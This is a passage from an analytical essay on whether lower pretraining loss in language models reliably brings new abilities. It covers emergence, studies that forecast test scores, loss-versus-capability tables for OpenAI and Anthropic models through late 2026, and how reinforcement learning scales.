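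The next few models will narrow them too. Pachocki expects more new abilities as OpenAI's models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70. If METR's later line continued, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027, about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. If the floor is close to 0.7, the curve will flatten before then, and someone looking only at the dates could mistake the flattening for a wall.

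## When loss stays smooth and abilities do not

Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. A scaling law predicts only the loss, so he is also assuming that lower loss brings new abilities. That assumption could be false even if every new model's loss matched the law's prediction.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. A member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, stated the strong version by saying that lower test loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

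The usual argument for the strong hypothesis is that a model can't predict unseen text well by memorising. It has to summarise the regularities behind the text, and a good enough summary might amount to a model of the world that produced it. Some direct evidence for this comes from a language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced the moves it predicted.

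Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the weak hypothesis is easy to refute, since loss could stop falling as compute grows. (An unknown floor and the freedom to add breaks make the hypothesis harder to refute than they suggest.) But they consider it uninteresting by itself, because few people would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. They think the strong hypothesis matters more but can't be refuted in its current form, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks a hoped-for ability, supporters can expect it from a still larger one, and they can count any new ability that does appear as a success.

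Abilities are also hard to measure in language models. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because a person's results on different tests correlate, but nobody has shown that a language model's results do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore dismiss reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had IQs of 150 and 100 as effectively meaningless.

Their criticism applies to the vaguest form of the hypothesis. Researchers can test narrower versions, such as the claim that small models' results predict a large model's test scores, or that two models with the same loss have the same abilities.

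### How a smooth curve can produce a sudden ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included following a logical argument and interpreting figures of speech. On many tests, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of scale and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the steep rise often came from the scoring. GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the researchers counted only completely correct answers, but the same models improved gradually when scored by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one. The researchers also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable score.

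The effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long, and a model's average loss on those tokens is L. The chance that the model produces the whole answer is the product of the 20 token probabilities, or e^(−20L). In the invented example below, L halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a power law with an exponent of 0.30.

| Compute | Loss per token | Typical probability of each correct token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
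|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 98% | 73% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, although the loss halves between them. The score then climbs from about 1 to 54 as compute grows from 100 to 100,000. Nothing special happens to the model at any point in the table. The negative logarithm of the success rate, which is 20L, would form a straight line if plotted against compute on log-log axes.

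This explains how abilities can seem to appear suddenly, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares about the last column. A gentler score also doesn't smooth out every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that other researchers have found breakthroughs that remain abrupt.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can also fall while the loss improves. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and its closest rival 0.15, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.30 and the rival 0.35. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger model gets the question wrong. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer does not measure.

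### Forecasting test scores

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of language models. They asked whether each score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss in a suitable way, so that a researcher could extend the line to larger models. It did for 18 of them, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

| Pattern | What happened as loss fell |
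|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores got worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores changed direction |
| Noisy | Scores improved, but erratically |
| Trendless | Scores showed no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Scores stayed flat and then rose steeply |

The text used to measure the loss could change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by testing them on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same line. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

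Small differences in set-up also affected the trends. Two research groups had run ten of the same tests on similar models, and the trends differed noticeably on three. On CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had given the models different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

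The BoolQ result is a reason not to treat 39 per cent as the share of abilities predictable in principle, because some of the trendless tests might have shown a trend with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

Later that year a team at Apple got better forecasts by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with the formula

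−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counted as zero. This is exactly the form of the 20-token example, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power law while the success rate itself traces an S. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their results, and they don't offer a mechanism for it.

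They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the main test, they fitted the curve to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. They compared the curve with a one-break version of the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the 12 tests.

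| Test | Subject | Power law in −log Q | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 | – | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Researchers more commonly use two stages, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. In a separate comparison, this method had an average error of more than 4 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct power law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

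The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as unpredictable, while Krajewski and colleagues at Apple designed their formula to fit one. The Apple team also kept the training recipe and the mixture of text fixed, and for the main test they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. When they switched to training on C4 alone, accuracy on code and mathematics fell to chance.

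They also excluded from the fit any result less than 5 points above guessing, because such results were too noisy. Their method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once a model has begun to show it, but not when the ability will first appear, which is the prediction Rushing and Gomez-Lavin wanted. OpenAI made a similar forecast over a longer range, predicting GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

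The Apple formula sets no minimum error rate, so it implies that enough compute would bring perfect scores. Real tests contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions, so Krajewski and colleagues also give a version with a ceiling below 100 per cent. Without that ceiling, someone could mistake the effect of a test's faulty questions for a limit on the models.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Earlier studies that Lourie and colleagues review found that models with the same pretraining loss tended to get similar scores, even if they differed in size or amount of training text. The figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show that this doesn't hold for finished products, so loss isn't a sufficient measure of their ability.

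He compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores below come from 机器之心's account. Loss is comparable only between models tested on the same text.

| Model | Text used to measure loss | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 142.5 |
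| o3 | OpenAI's code | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's code | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's data | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's data | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's data | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. In Epoch AI's public version of the index, the scores are 128.8 for GPT-4o (confidence interval 124.2 to 130.7) and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two versions agree closely on these models.

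Abilities can change abruptly while loss stays smooth mainly because of reinforcement learning, whose effects the pretraining loss doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla exponent, cutting compute to a tenth raises reducible loss by about 40 per cent, so two models could differ by that much in reducible loss and perform equally well.

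Loss and ability also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best index score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was near the start of its long plateau. After the loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, the index didn't speed up nearly as much, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心. A given drop in loss therefore didn't correspond to the same gain in index points in both periods.

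By late 2026, the scores on Anthropic's version of the index were much higher:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
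| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 176.4 |

Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's Astra in a public one, so the 3 points by which Astra trails Fable 5.2 may not reflect a real difference. Among the Claude models, lower loss mostly went with a higher score. The exception is August's internal model, which scored 1.6 points less than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss, and 3.6 points less than Fable 5.2 despite almost the same loss. Loss seems to be a useful guide to ability within one company over a few months, but it is a poor one when developers change how they train their models after pretraining.

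### The scaling curves of reinforcement learning

If much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning, then how reinforcement learning scales matters as much as how pretraining scales. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was an exception that used about ten times as much pretraining compute as earlier models, but OpenAI soon retired it.

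The most systematic public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solved as its reinforcement learning went on, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model could solve at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 hours. It solves 24 per cent of the problems after 100 hours, 40 per cent after 1,000, 56 per cent after 10,000 and 59.6 per cent after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 points.

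Unlike a pure power law, this curve has a characteristic scale, C_mid. Well beyond it, the gap below the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), much as loss approaches its floor under a power law with a floor. But with B = 1, ten times the compute removes about 90 per cent of the remaining gap, compared with 30 per cent of the reducible loss under the Chinchilla law. Reinforcement learning with these constants would achieve most of its gains within two or three factors of ten in compute, while pretraining would continue to improve slowly over many more.

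Unlike the floor in a loss curve, the ceiling depends partly on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes in method raised or lowered the ceiling, A, while others changed only how fast a model approached it. A method that looked better in short runs could have the lower ceiling. They also used the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to forecast the rest, so the curves can be predictable once a developer settles on a stable method.

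A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore mean only that the model has learned most of what it can from that method and those problems. It is not evidence that the pretraining law has failed. Performance on a fixed set of problems must flatten at some point, because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of them, but harder problems or a stronger base model could start a new curve.

### What loss says about ability

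In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki treats pretraining as creating abilities and later training as drawing them out. He matches abilities to levels of loss on OpenAI's code. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation; at about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning; and at about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves ability without reducing the loss.

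On this view, o3 doesn't contradict the link between loss and ability, because reinforcement learning only brought out what a base model at 0.90 already contained. This is possible but hard to refute, since any ability that later training produces could count as one the base model already had. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 has the weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identified, because Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be.

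The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions whether lower loss causes models to get better at mathematics. Almost everything about the models improves over time, so the two would coincide even if one didn't cause the other.

Kaplan also values loss as a research tool, and considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute. But he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development, which Pachocki had proposed doing in combination with other measurements. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan points out that a developer could also make the measured loss worse without weakening the finished model, and at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. If companies had a reason to do this, a published loss curve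 could bend upwards even though their models were as capable as before.

Other critics doubt the connection between loss and abilities for different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws describe only perplexity, whereas users care about new abilities, and no law guarantees that those will keep appearing. New abilities have appeared since then, but there is still no such law. Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) focuses more on where progress comes from than on whether it will continue. Hooker notes that small models now often outperform much larger ones, and argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing.

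Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the improvement in 2026 probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. He also objects to METR's best-known measure of ability, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, because a 50 per cent success rate is too low to count as reliable.

The 20-token example supports him on reliability. Under its power law, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent takes about 43 times the compute, and raising it from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 1.3 million times. If a computer can check the answers, though, a developer can let the model try again. In Krajewski and colleagues' programming tests, the chance of at least one correct solution rose predictably with the number of attempts, and each extra attempt helped more for models trained with more compute.

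A developer could test Pachocki's account by taking several base models, with losses from about 0.90 down to 0.76, and giving each the same reinforcement learning on the same problems until its performance levelled off. If the final performance rose steadily as the loss fell, loss would indicate what later training can draw out. If the oldest base model reached nearly the same level as the newest, reinforcement learning would be mainly responsible for recent abilities.
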